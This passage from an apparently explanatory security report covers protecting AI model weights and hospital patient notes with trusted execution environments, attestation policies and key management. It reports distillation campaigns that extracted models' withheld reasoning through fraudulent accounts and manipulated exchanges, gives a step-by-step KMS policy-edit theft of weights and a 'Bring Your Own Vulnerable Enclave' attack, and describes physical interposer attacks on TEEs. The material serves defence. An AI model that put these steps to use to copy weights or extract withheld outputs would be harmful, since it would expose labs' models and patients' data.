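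Rate limits are harder to get right because an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. The provider would have to count queries from all its customers together, and Carlini and colleagues point out that this shared record creates its own privacy risk.

### Copying what the model can do

The campaigns that labs have reported since then copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned,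 so limits on each account do little to stop distillation.

US agencies have made broader accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and puts the total at billions of tokens since late 2024. Some of its details deserve caution, because it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek had copied from by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

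OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, describes the clearest case of copying that isolation would not have stopped. The campaign's operators wanted the reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before an answer, which OpenAI withholds from customers. They got it by manipulating their own exchanges with the models, without breaking any encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations.

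Labs have responded by restricting outputs as well as accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new measures cut the data distillers obtain by around 90% to 99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic limits how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and imposes usage caps and bans. It also charges for some blocked queries.

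The classifier's mistakes also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic puts false positives below 0.1%, but Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that this evidence comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company does not know how long the defences will last. Some developers also had to change their software to work with the new restrictions.

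Detection depends on seeing the prompts, or at least patterns in them. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful data analysis that looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A lab that cannot read its customers' prompts would have to run such checks inside the TEE or rely on account details and traffic volumes.

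The lab has even less information about how its model is used when the sealed model runs in the hospital's server room. NVIDIA's rules keep operational logs from the model provider, so the lab would not notice if someone at the hospital sent millions of queries to train a copy. The lab would have to build any limit on the number or form of answers into the approved program before delivering it.

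## Who writes the attestation policy and who inspects the code

If the lab builds a limit into its program, or promises that the program will not log notes, the other parties see only a hash of the program. Each party must decide which hashes to accept. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes two checks for a proprietary model that handles private data. The lab confirms that the TEE is genuine and uncompromised before it releases the key to the weights. The customer confirms that the TEE is running exactly the approved model and inference code.

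When the lab rents its machines from the cloud company, the three parties' requirements would look like this:

| What the party cares about | Lab | Hospital | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine TEE, GPU in confidential mode | Required | Required | No requirement |
| Debugging | Off | Off | No requirement |
| Firmware | No older than a set version | No older than a set version | Freedom to install updates |
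| Program | A loader the lab has approved, which never outputs the weights | A program that someone the hospital trusts has inspected | One that cannot break out onto the host |
| Logging of notes and summaries | No requirement | None | No requirement |
| Outbound connections | None that could carry the weights | Only to destinations the hospital has approved | Within the cloud's network rules |
| Memory, processors and restarts | No requirement | No requirement | The cloud company keeps control |

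The cloud company usually doesn't need an attestation policy because it runs the hypervisor and can stop any virtual machine. With Tyche, however, the cloud company has to check that it can still reclaim its resources.

Cohere says its policy for AMD machines on Azure requires that the host be unable to debug the virtual machine, that no migration agent move it to another host, and that the processor's firmware meet a minimum version. On Intel machines, firmware without the latest patches triggers a warning rather than a refusal, and Cohere advises customers with sensitive workloads to review the warning. Whether firmware is current enough is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and the lab and the hospital might disagree.

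A lab can also attach its requirements to the weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a developer preview from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE. The model's builder signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets them. Because the standard "protects the model from the customer", as OPAQUE's Imran Siddique puts it, a hospital using the model would still need its own policy for its data.

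### One measurement, two answers

An attestation policy can make only fairly simple checks. Intel's *Policy builder tool* (2024) converts the policy writer's list of claims and allowed values into equality tests. Such a policy can require that debugging is off, because the hardware reports that setting directly. The hardware can't report whether a program logs patient notes, so a hospital has to find a program that doesn't and put that program's hash in its policy.

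Suppose the lab adds a fault log to its inference program that sends the full text of any failed request to the lab's server, so that an engineer can reproduce the problem. The new version has a new hash. The lab adds the hash to its policy because the weights are as safe as before, and the machine gets the key to the weights. The hospital's policy lists only the old version, so its software does not send any notes. Both parties checked the same measurement and correctly made different decisions, because the new version can expose the hospital's notes to the lab but doesn't put the weights at greater risk.

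The hospital gets this protection only if it decides for itself which versions to accept. If it copies the lab's list, its software will accept the new version too, and the notes of any patient whose request fails will be written to the lab's log.

The measurement also has to cover the settings. If the program reads its logging setting from a file that the measurement leaves out, the hash is the same whether logging is on or off. On AMD machines, Cohere measures the guest configuration and the rules on which containers and processes may run, as well as the kernel and the read-only file system. A measurement taken too early also misses whatever the machine loads afterwards. According to the audit report that Phala hosts, the reviewers of dstack, the component that Phala and NEAR AI both build on, checked whether the measurements reflect the necessary events at the right time, and how the development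 and production images differ.

### Why a matching hash doesn't make a program safe

Attestation only identifies a program, so a dishonest lab that designed its program from the start to copy notes could still pass every check.

Cohere acknowledges to customers that any code running inside the TEE can see their plaintext, so that code has to be trustworthy. kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), a post about a similar system, says that a signed report and its certificates show that the measurements came from a genuine TEE but are not enough to establish trust in the workload.

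*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Attestation lets an outside auditor confirm that the agency used the declared model and rubric on an unaltered proposal, but it doesn't show that the score was fair. Bicakci leaves that question to model audits, bias analyses and human reviewers. The hospital likewise needs somebody to examine the program, because the hash only identifies it.

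A program written in good faith can also have flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how the program reads its input could let an attacker run other code inside the TEE. A measurement taken at start-up would not normally change if that happened. The attacker at NEAR AI also got in through software flaws.

### A program everyone can read and rebuild

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a generic loader, source code that the parties can audit, and a way to confirm that the running program was built from that source.

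The lab has no reason to hide the loader's source code from the hospital, because the loader contains none of the lab's secrets and receives the architecture and weights as encrypted data.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose two ways to own the source code. With shared source, the lab and the cloud company own the code together, and each can check it for leaks of information they want to protect. With open source, anyone can read the code, including the hospital. They say all parties must be able to audit the source, but only open source gives the data owner that right. Under shared source, the hospital would rely on the cloud company to protect its notes, and it may distrust the cloud company as much as the lab.

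Reading the source code isn't enough, because the measurement is a hash of the compiled program. Suppose the lab publishes clean source code, then compiles a version with a few added lines that copy the notes and gives the hospital that version's hash. An auditor who reads the published source finds nothing wrong, and once the hospital puts the hash in its policy, every later check succeeds. If the cloud company compiled the program instead, it could add lines that copy the weights. A build that one party controls therefore gives the others no assurance, even if they have read the source carefully.

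Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways around this.

Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time. A reproducible build removes these differences, so the same source always produces the same file and the same hash. One party builds and publishes the program, and the others build it themselves to check that their results match the published file. Every stage must be reproducible, which usually includes compiling the program, packing it into a container image and turning that into an image for the TEE. This is achievable for at least some software of this kind. Help Net Security reports OPAQUE's claim that two independent builds of its software kit matched across 5,948 files.

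If the build isn't reproducible, an analyst can use a tool such as BinDiff to compare the compiled program with the source. This seems to give weaker assurance than a reproducible build, because someone has to judge whether each difference is harmless.

In a **trusted outside build**, a separate company or open-source project owns the program, builds it and publishes evidence from one of the other two methods. The hospital then trusts that organisation instead of the lab. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution against assuming that an open-source community has checked the program. Their caution seems right, given that four volunteer reviews missed the flaw in Venice's encryption.

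Reproducible builds also protect an honest lab. An intruder who takes over the lab's build server could slip code into the program without the lab noticing, but somebody else's build would then give a different hash. This check fails if everyone uses the same corrupted tools, because every build would contain the same malicious code and the hashes would match. A 2016 security talk that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite showed that build tools for Intel's enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them.

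The proposal's main weakness is the amount of code. Besides the loader, the image may contain a Python interpreter, machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and parts of an operating system, and a flaw in any of these could expose both secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the loader needs. Even then, a hospital is unlikely to have staff who can audit the code, so in practice it would depend on a hired auditor.

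### NVIDIA's case for agreeing without the source

NVIDIA takes a more commercial view. In its design for customers' premises, the parties agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network paths, logging rules, attestation evidence and a policy for releasing keys. They don't need unrestricted access to each other's proprietary code. They can add source reviews, outside audits and evidence of reproducible builds, especially for code that handles regulated data. Patient notes are regulated in most countries, so the hospital would probably be one of those cases.

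This approach is defensible because companies routinely buy closed software, and few of them could learn much from reading an inference engine's source code. A signature identifies who supplied the program, so the hospital knows whom it could sue. More importantly, the hospital can block unapproved connections on its own network, even if the lab is dishonest.

Much of the software around the model is open source. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a May 2026 version of the design built from open-source components, except for the vault that holds the keys. The hospital could inspect the container software and the tools that gather the evidence, but not the lab's own program, which handles the notes.

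The argument is much weaker in a rented cloud, where the lab and the cloud company together control the network, so the hospital can't enforce a rule about outbound connections. The hospital can check such a rule through attestation if the rule is part of the measured configuration. But some component inside the TEE then has to enforce the rule against the lab's program, and the hospital needs assurance about that component. Signatures don't help if the hospital distrusts whoever signed the program.

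### When the serving code is itself a trade secret

A lab may regard its serving code as nearly as valuable as its weights. The code determines how the service splits a model across GPUs, groups requests and saves computation, and so how much each answer costs. NVIDIA promises that, in its design for customers' premises, the model provider keeps exclusive control of its source code as well as its weights.

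Pattern Labs and Anthropic's proposal can handle a secret architecture if the lab can describe it as data, such as an ordered list of standard operations. The public loader reads the list and carries out operations that everyone has already inspected. The proposal has a problem if the lab's advantage is custom code. The lab could encrypt this code and deliver it with the weights, but then the public loader would be running a secret program. The hospital could verify the loader's hash but would know nothing about the code that handles its notes.

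The secret program can have a hash too. In Bicakci's design, the measurement covers the confidential model and rubric, so an auditor can confirm which version the agency used without the agency publishing either. The same method would show the hospital that the lab is still running last month's version. If a trusted auditor has read that version under a confidentiality agreement, compiled it and published the hash, the hospital can reasonably accept it. Without such an audit, the hospital knows only that the program hasn't changed.

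NCC Group (2025), an outside firm, reviewed the source code of the launcher in Google's Confidential Space, a service that runs programs in TEEs, and also tested the launcher in operation. Its report covers version 0.3.2, and the findings don't automatically apply to later versions.

NVIDIA's approach handles secret code better as long as the model runs in the hospital's building, because blocking the network doesn't require knowing what the program does. The path left open for key release is still a risk. In a rented cloud, a hospital that can't inspect the code has to find an auditor that both sides accept, or confine the lab's program as Tyche does. Otherwise the lab can read the notes, and the hospital has to rely on the contract to prevent it.

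### Approving the next version

All of this has to happen again whenever the software changes. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* explains that any change to the vault's image, model or configuration changes the measurements, and that Cohere's build process then registers the new values. A hospital that insisted on inspecting each version first would keep its old policy until the inspection was finished. If Cohere moved the vault to the new version before then, the hospital's software would stop connecting and its doctors would lose access until the auditor was done.

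Cohere's system largely favours convenience. On AMD machines, according to Cohere, the customer's proxy downloads new policies from a public repository called Integritee and installs one only if it carries a valid signature from that repository's release process. Cohere therefore approves the new measurement, and the proxy accepts it after checking that the approval is genuine.

The signature also ties each release to Rekor, a public transparency log run by the open-source project Sigstore. Anyone can read the log, and its structure would reveal if its operator deleted or altered an entry. Homebrew, an independent open-source project that installs software on Apple's computers, also adopted Sigstore's signatures in May 2024. The Python package index followed that November, and NVIDIA began using them for the models in its catalogue in July 2025.

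With a log, Cohere can't give one hospital an altered version without leaving a public entry that someone might question. The log doesn't stop Cohere from releasing a bad version to everyone, and it helps only if somebody reads it. If the source code is secret, readers can see that a new version exists but not what it does. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research prototype for Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100, also combines attestation with verifiable software logs.

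Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone starts a retired program with a known flaw, passes attestation because the program's hash is still on the approved list, and then exploits the flaw. They discuss it as a threat to the weights, but it would also expose the hospital's notes if the hospital's policy still accepted the old version. Both parties therefore have to delete old hashes as well as add new ones.

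The cloud company is also involved in the process through its firmware. Cohere's policy accepts only certain versions of Azure's firmware, so when Microsoft installs a new one, Cohere presumably has to approve it before the proxies will connect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's generic loader would at least mean fewer updates from the lab, since one loader can serve many models.

### Who runs the verifier

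A policy protects the hospital only if the verifier applies it correctly. In Trustee, an open-source verifier, one service receives the evidence, another checks it against the attestation policy, and a third supplies the reference values, according to kvant. Anyone who can change those values can make a malicious program pass. The documentation for Confidential Containers, the project that uses Trustee, therefore says to deploy it in a trusted environment. NVIDIA lists a compromised attestation administrator among the threats that its design doesn't cover.

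Since the lab and the hospital distrust each other, neither should rely on a verifier that the other controls. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* assigns the workload's measurements and policy versions to the model provider and the software vendor, and the verifier to the platform provider and the key-release authority. This division suits the lab better than the hospital, which has to run its own check if it wants to verify independently how its notes are handled.

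Cohere's proxy does most of this for AMD machines, but Cohere wrote the proxy, so a customer that distrusts Cohere has to examine it too. Cohere says the proxy's source code is open for inspection. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* advises customers to pin the proxy to a specific version in production, so that it updates only when they choose. Cohere also hosts a proxy for demonstrations, which is disabled by default, and warns that using it means trusting Cohere with the proxy layer. A hospital that kept using the demonstration proxy would be sending its notes to Cohere in readable form.

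### How much of Cohere's code is open

Cohere's promise that customers don't need to trust it depends largely on outsiders being able to inspect and rebuild its code. In August 2026, Cohere described its build process, container policy and container images as open source. But on 16 September, Kerner reported that Cohere still planned to open the full serving stack, so auditors could confirm the stack doesn't log, export or leak data.

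The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the container images should include the serving software. Cohere may have published only some of the components, or it may have documented the product before finishing it. The service was still in beta in August. By mid-November, Cohere was saying that the vault image, the container policy and the workload were all open and reproducibly built. The missing code may have been published by then, but the documentation doesn't give a date.

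Without the source, a customer can still check that Cohere didn't substitute a different policy. Cohere explains how to compare the hash of the policy that the proxy applied with the hash of the published one. To check that the approved measurements match the published source, somebody has to build the image from that source and compare the results. On its attestation pages, Cohere invites outsiders to do this but names nobody who has. Until an independent party reports a match, the hospital has to rely on Cohere's account of what the code does with its notes.

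## Who holds the keys and who can change the release rules

A list of approved hashes protects the weights only as long as nobody can rewrite the list. The KMS and the key broker apply it when a TEE requests a decryption key, so the lab's security also depends on who administers them.

### Two keys for one file

The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, but a KMS normally handles only short pieces of data such as keys. Labs therefore commonly use envelope encryption. The lab encrypts the weights with a data key, and the KMS encrypts the data key with a second key, called the key encryption key. The encrypted data key, or wrapped key, is useless by itself, so the lab can store it beside the encrypted weights.

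When the model starts, the TEE sends the wrapped data key to the KMS along with its attestation evidence. The KMS checks the evidence, unwraps the data key and encrypts it to the TEE's public key. The key encryption key never leaves the KMS, but the KMS releases the data key because the program in the TEE needs it to decrypt the weights.

This lets the lab replace the key encryption key by re-encrypting a few dozen bytes instead of the whole file. A stolen data key, however, still opens every copy of the file encrypted with it, even after the lab replaces the key encryption key. A lab that sells its sealed model to 100 hospitals could limit the damage by giving each hospital its own data key, but it would then have to produce 100 different encrypted files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one KMS key. They also warn that a cipher can safely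 encrypt only a certain amount of data per key, and that weights are large enough for this limit to matter in practice.

A good KMS never reveals its keys and performs only a few operations with them, such as decryption. A thief therefore needs only permission to decrypt under the KMS's policy, not the key itself. Anyone who can edit the policy can grant themselves that permission, so in effect they can decrypt the weights.

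### How an administrator's account opens the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example set on Amazon's cloud. The lab has done everything properly. Its encrypted weights are in a storage bucket, and the KMS decrypts only for an attested TEE. An attacker then takes over the lab's cloud administrator account:

1. The attacker looks through the account and finds the bucket with the encrypted weights.
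2. The attacker finds out which KMS key protects them.
3. With a small edit to that key's policy, the attacker adds permission for themselves.
4. The attacker asks the KMS to decrypt, and it does, because the policy now allows it.

An attacker who edits the release rules never touches the TEE, and its isolation and attestation would keep working. A phishing email, leaked access token, compromised workstation or recruited employee could be enough to start such an attack. A careless rule can have the same result even if nobody edits it, for instance if it accepts requests from outside the TEE or from a TEE in debug mode.

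The cloud company could also bypass the policy, since it runs the KMS. Some cloud companies make this harder by restricting their own staff. Amazon designed the Nitro System, the platform beneath its virtual machines, to give its operators no access. It wrote this into its service terms, and an outside firm has reviewed the claim. But these restrictions don't help against someone using the lab's own administrator account, because to the cloud company that person looks like a customer changing a setting.

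Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption, which helps the lab investigate a theft but may not prevent it. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a TEE loads the weights. This works for a model that runs for weeks without a restart, but a service that starts new machines every hour to meet demand would need the KMS online nearly all the time.

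### Three places for the KMS

A KMS in the lab's account with the cloud company is the most convenient choice, partly because some of these services can already check a TEE's evidence. The lab still has to trust the cloud company and the security of its own account.

The lab could instead run a KMS on its own machine, in its own building or with a different cloud company. Then neither the original cloud company nor someone using a stolen account there could release the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this setup eliminates the risk that an attacker edits the policy, but that seems too strong, because an attacker who takes over the lab's machine could presumably edit the policy there. The lab also has to build a secure KMS itself, protect its connection over an outside network and validate the evidence correctly. If its software checks signatures badly, an attacker could replace the approved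 program with a malicious one and still receive the key.

The third place is inside the TEE that runs the model, which is in effect what RAND requires for SL4. The KMS generates the key there, and the key never leaves. But protected memory is lost when the machine restarts, and some TEEs based on virtual machines have neither persistent storage nor a way to generate the same secret again. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe keeping one TEE running permanently with the key in its memory, which adds further engineering problems. A power cut could destroy the only key. If several TEEs hold copies to prevent that, they need a rule about which other TEEs may receive one, and somebody has to be able to update the rule when the software changes.

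Some designs fall between these options. In Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a company that sells a confidential version of Kubernetes puts the key broker in a separate confidential virtual machine from the model. The model provider supplies the key and the policy. The customer gets an encrypted file that only the approved program, started with the approved settings, can open.

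The company found that ordinary attestation wasn't precise enough for this. In its system, one attestation covers a whole server and doesn't include containers that start later. Two containers on the same server would present identical evidence, so if the broker relied only on that evidence, any program on the server could collect another program's key. The company therefore had to give each workload its own identity, and it couldn't get that identity from Kubernetes' control software because it treats that software as hostile.

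In a conventional company, the infrastructure team might control network access, an application team might write the KMS policy and a security team might keep the logs. Confidential AI puts the rules for all three in one policy, which is easier to check, but a single bad edit can do more damage.

### Who can decrypt, alone or together

The next table applies these options to the lab's model on the rented cloud. It assumes that the hardware and the approved program work, and that the lab has kept no readable copy of the weights or the data key. The lab and the cloud company can copy the encrypted file, but the hospital can't. Each party also stands for anyone who has taken over its accounts.

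| Who controls the key | Who can get the weights alone | Which pairs can get them together |
|---|---|---|
| KMS on the cloud company's service | Lab or cloud company | Any pair that includes the lab or the cloud company |
| KMS on the lab's own machine | Lab | Any pair that includes the lab |
| KMS inside the TEE, rules that nobody can change | Nobody | None |
| KMS inside the TEE, lab can approve new programs | Lab | Any pair that includes the lab |
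| Independent authority that follows the lab's instructions | Lab | Any pair that includes the lab; authority and cloud company |
| Independent authority that can refuse the lab's changes | Nobody | Authority and lab; authority and cloud company |
| Key split among lab, hospital and cloud company, any two shares suffice | Nobody | Any pair |
| Key split between lab and authority, both shares needed | Nobody | Lab and authority |

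In the sealed-model arrangement, the hospital runs the servers instead of the cloud company, so putting an ordinary KMS on them would give the hospital both the file and the key.

Only unchangeable rules keep every party out, but if someone found a flaw in the approved program, the lab could not move the key to a corrected version. It would have to keep using the flawed program or lose the model. Most labs will want some way to approve updates, and whoever controls those approvals can approve a program that prints the weights.

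An independent authority, such as the key-release authority in NVIDIA's design for customers' premises, can limit this power. Spectro Cloud, which manages computing infrastructure, describes a commercial version in which it keeps the GPU servers in the state that attestation requires, while another company, Fortanix, checks the evidence and releases the keys.

Such an authority protects the weights against the lab's own staff only if it can refuse a change. In the virtual-machine version of NVIDIA's design, the model provider defines the policy and the authority implements it. If the authority implements every policy it receives, an intruder in the lab's systems can still get a malicious program approved. The authority is also a new target, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that any outsider hosting the KMS could decrypt the weights if it obtained the encrypted file, unless something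 stronger than software rules prevents this.

### Splitting the key

With a split key, no single organisation has a key to misuse. Adi Shamir published a standard method for splitting keys in 1979. For example, suppose the key is 20. The lab picks another secret number, 7, and adds it once, twice and three times to get three shares: 27, 34 and 41. The holders of the first two shares can subtract 27 from 34 to find the 7, then subtract 7 from 27 to recover the key. Someone with only the 27 can't do this, because any key is possible without knowing the secret number. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

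If the key shares were combined on an ordinary server, whoever controlled it would have the whole key. Each holder should therefore check the TEE's evidence against its own policy and encrypt its share to the TEE's public key, so that the shares are combined only inside the TEE. An attacker would then have to fool or take over two organisations to get a malicious program approved.

Splitting the key among the three parties in the running example would serve the lab poorly, because the hospital and the cloud company could together decrypt its weights without the lab's share. Splitting it between the lab and an independent authority, with both shares required, avoids this, but either one could then keep the model from restarting by withholding or losing its share. The lab could accept that risk or add backup shares, as long as it keeps them where no outsider can combine them.

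### Keys for the prompts

The hospital can choose its own arrangement, because the keys to its notes can be separate from the keys to the weights. The TEE can create the hospital's keys, as in Cohere's service, or a KMS can hold them for the hospital.

In this table, the lab and the cloud company can both copy the encrypted notes passing through the service. The hospital can always read them.

| Who controls the key to the notes | Who else can read them alone | Which pairs can read them together |
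|---|---|---|
| TEE creates it, hospital approves each program | Nobody | None |
| TEE creates it, hospital accepts the lab's approvals automatically | Lab | Any pair that includes the lab |
| KMS on the hospital's premises | Nobody | None |
| KMS on the cloud company's service, hospital's account | Cloud company | Any pair that includes the cloud company |
| KMS at an independent authority | Nobody | Authority and lab; authority and cloud company |

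A hospital that wants to keep its notes secret from the cloud company therefore gains little from a KMS that the cloud company runs, even if the account is in the hospital's name. The hospital can run its own KMS, but then the model can't open any notes while that KMS is unavailable.

The two methods also differ in what happens to old notes. If the TEE creates its keys at each start and keeps them only in memory, notes from before the last restart become unreadable, even to someone who recorded all the encrypted traffic. With a KMS, the hospital can let the TEE reopen last month's conversation, but an attacker who gains control of the KMS's rules can reopen it too. The hospital would probably do best to use keys from the TEE for single requests and its own KMS for any history it keeps. A customer could also hold the key to a lab's safety logs this way.

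### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE published its Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 to try to standardise the release of weights to a customer's machines. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the roles in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The builder, here the lab, approves the software that will serve the model, and a custodian runs the key-release service. Both sign a manifest that identifies the weights, the accepted measurements and the evidence that the hardware must supply.

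When the hospital starts the model in its server room, key release works much as it does in the rented cloud. The program in the TEE asks the custodian's key broker for a single-use challenge. The main processor supplies evidence, and so does the GPU if the manifest requires it. The broker compares the evidence with the manifest, checks that nobody has revoked the approval, and encrypts the model's key to the public key in the evidence.

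The broker also has to be set up in advance to use a particular manifest. Otherwise the hospital could write a manifest that approved its own software, sign it with its own keys and present it to the broker, and the signatures would be valid even though they came from the wrong party.

If changes require two signatures, neither the lab nor the custodian can legitimately change the rules alone. But the requirement applies to the manifest, while the custodian's broker releases the key. A dishonest custodian could presumably set its broker to trust a different manifest, so the lab should choose the custodian as carefully as any other key-release authority.

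OPAQUE supplies 91 tests with the software. According to Help Net Security, they are divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests. The Agentic AI Foundation post says they cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the record of models derived from other models. Siddique reports that the software passed all 91, and calls this a self-test, not independent certification. He also ran a small example in which the broker released a key for the approved measurement and refused when he supplied a different measurement.

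These results show that the program follows its own rules. They provide little evidence about whether real hardware keeps the weights secret, because the tests use made-up certificates for the processor evidence and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary program, with a placeholder instead of a real key. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud, which is more relevant but is the developer's own account. A lab would have to repeat the test on the machine it plans to use.

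More tests of this kind couldn't show whether an approved program exports the weights or whether an attacker is signing false evidence with a key extracted from the hardware.

### Withdrawing access after the weights are loaded

A lab might want to withdraw access because the hospital has stopped paying, a contract has ended or someone has found a flaw. It can tell the broker to refuse further requests, but that alone doesn't stop a model that is already running, because the TEE has the data key and has decrypted the weights. The refusal takes effect only when the machine restarts, which could be months later.

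The Weight Custody Manifest adds renewable authorisation to deal with this. The program in the TEE has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails, it must stop answering requests and wipe its key. The hospital can block the renewal messages on its network, but that would only shut the model down sooner.

The lab must choose the renewal interval carefully. If the program renews every hour, a withdrawn model can run for up to an hour longer, and a broker fault lasting more than an hour stops the model at every hospital. Weekly renewal would prevent most of these outages but would let a model with a known flaw run for days. Renewal also strengthens the lab's position in a commercial dispute, because the lab can refuse to renew and so stop a model already running in the hospital's own building.

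Whether the shutdown works depends on the approved program. The program needs a reliable clock, because a host that could slow the clock could postpone the deadline. It also has to erase the key properly, and Siddique warns that a status change in the Python code doesn't prove that a production system has wiped its memory. Since the program no longer needs the key once the weights are decrypted, it also has to clear the weights from the main processor's memory and the GPU's memory.

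None of this can recover weights that have already left the TEE. Withdrawal is useful against a customer who should no longer run the model and against future thefts. The hospital can also have its KMS refuse further requests for its notes, but it can't take back what a program has already read.

### Old programs that can still obtain keys

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the misuse of a retired but still approved program a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Suppose the lab discovers that a malformed prompt can make its loader run an attacker's code. It fixes the loader and updates every server, but forgets to remove the old loader's hash from the KMS policy.

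The old loader wasn't secret, so an attacker at the cloud company may well have kept a copy. The attacker starts it in a genuine TEE. The hardware correctly reports the old hash, the KMS finds that hash on its list, and the TEE receives the data key. The attacker then sends the malformed prompt, takes control of the loader inside the TEE and copies the weights. Updating the servers doesn't prevent this, because the attacker supplies the old loader.

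The lab can prevent this only where the key is released. It should add the new hash, move its servers to the new version and then delete the old hash from every broker and KMS that might accept it. Deleting it earlier would stop any machine still running the old version from restarting. This is manageable with a single cloud service but harder with 100 hospitals that install updates on their own schedules, because the lab may have to choose between cutting off the hospitals that update slowly and leaving a known vulnerability open for all of them. Separate keys and policies for each hospital would at least let the lab confine the risk to the copies that are still out of date.

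A KMS inside the TEE can make it harder to remove an old program's access. Some hardware can derive a secret from the measurement of the program that requests it, so a program can get the same secret again after a restart. But an old program could also keep getting its secret without permission from an outside KMS. The lab could re-encrypt the weights for the new program and delete the old file, but an attacker who had kept a copy of that file could still open it with the old program.

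The hospital also has to remove old approvals, especially if a KMS holds the keys to its stored notes, because the flawed loader could then expose years of those notes as well as new ones.

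## Whether isolation holds against a party that owns the machine

Every rule for releasing a key relies on evidence signed by a chip. The owner of the machine containing that chip can open the case and attach a device to the motherboard. It is disputed whether an infrastructure operator that does this counts as an adversary, and how much of the protection described so far is real depends on the answer.

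Chip makers assume that the operator may attack through software but can be trusted with physical access to the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) reports that memory encryption on Intel and AMD servers counters passive attacks, such as removing memory chips to study them later, but that neither company claims to protect against active tampering with a running machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) points out that server trusted execution environments (TEEs) rely on the operator for physical security, although many applications use them specifically to avoid trusting the operator.

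Pattern Labs and Anthropic run into the same difficulty. They assume that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE and that each party distrusts the others, but they also require the service provider to guarantee that nobody has leaked the hardware's signing key. The lab and the hospital would then depend on a guarantee from a company they don't trust.

### The attacks published in 2025

Two groups of academics published three attacks in 2025. Each uses an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

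| Attack | Researchers | Processors | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham | Intel Xeon, third generation | Read and write access to memory that Intel SGX protects |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue University | Intel Xeon, third generation | Secrets protected by SGX, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University, van Schaik LLC | Intel Xeon, fourth and fifth generation, and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC with Zen 5 cores | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

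The Intel generations come from Intel's own statements, which don't cover AMD's chips.

The equipment for these physical attacks is cheap. KU Leuven says the Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros and needs only limited access to a server's motherboard. Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, where earlier work had estimated about $170,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system's kernel. That requirement is a real obstacle for a visiting technician but not for the machine's owner.

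WireTap and TEE.fail exploit how server processors encrypt memory. The same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up to protect as much as 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB, which is too little for a large model.

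Intel said its protection does not cover Battering RAM and WireTap, citing a paper it published in 2021, and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended an integrity mode on its newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change Intel's position. SecurityWeek reported that AMD also published an advisory, and Rezabek and colleagues say AMD too treats such attacks as out of scope.

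Intel's position is consistent with the limit it had stated four years earlier, but the problem remains. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it could not repair the memory encryption on current processors with a microcode update. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another attack, which used software alone rather than an interposer to extract the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. Milan is an older generation, so the attack is weak evidence about AMD's current chips. But it shows that physical security isn't always enough to protect a processor's keys.

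### What a stolen attestation key allows

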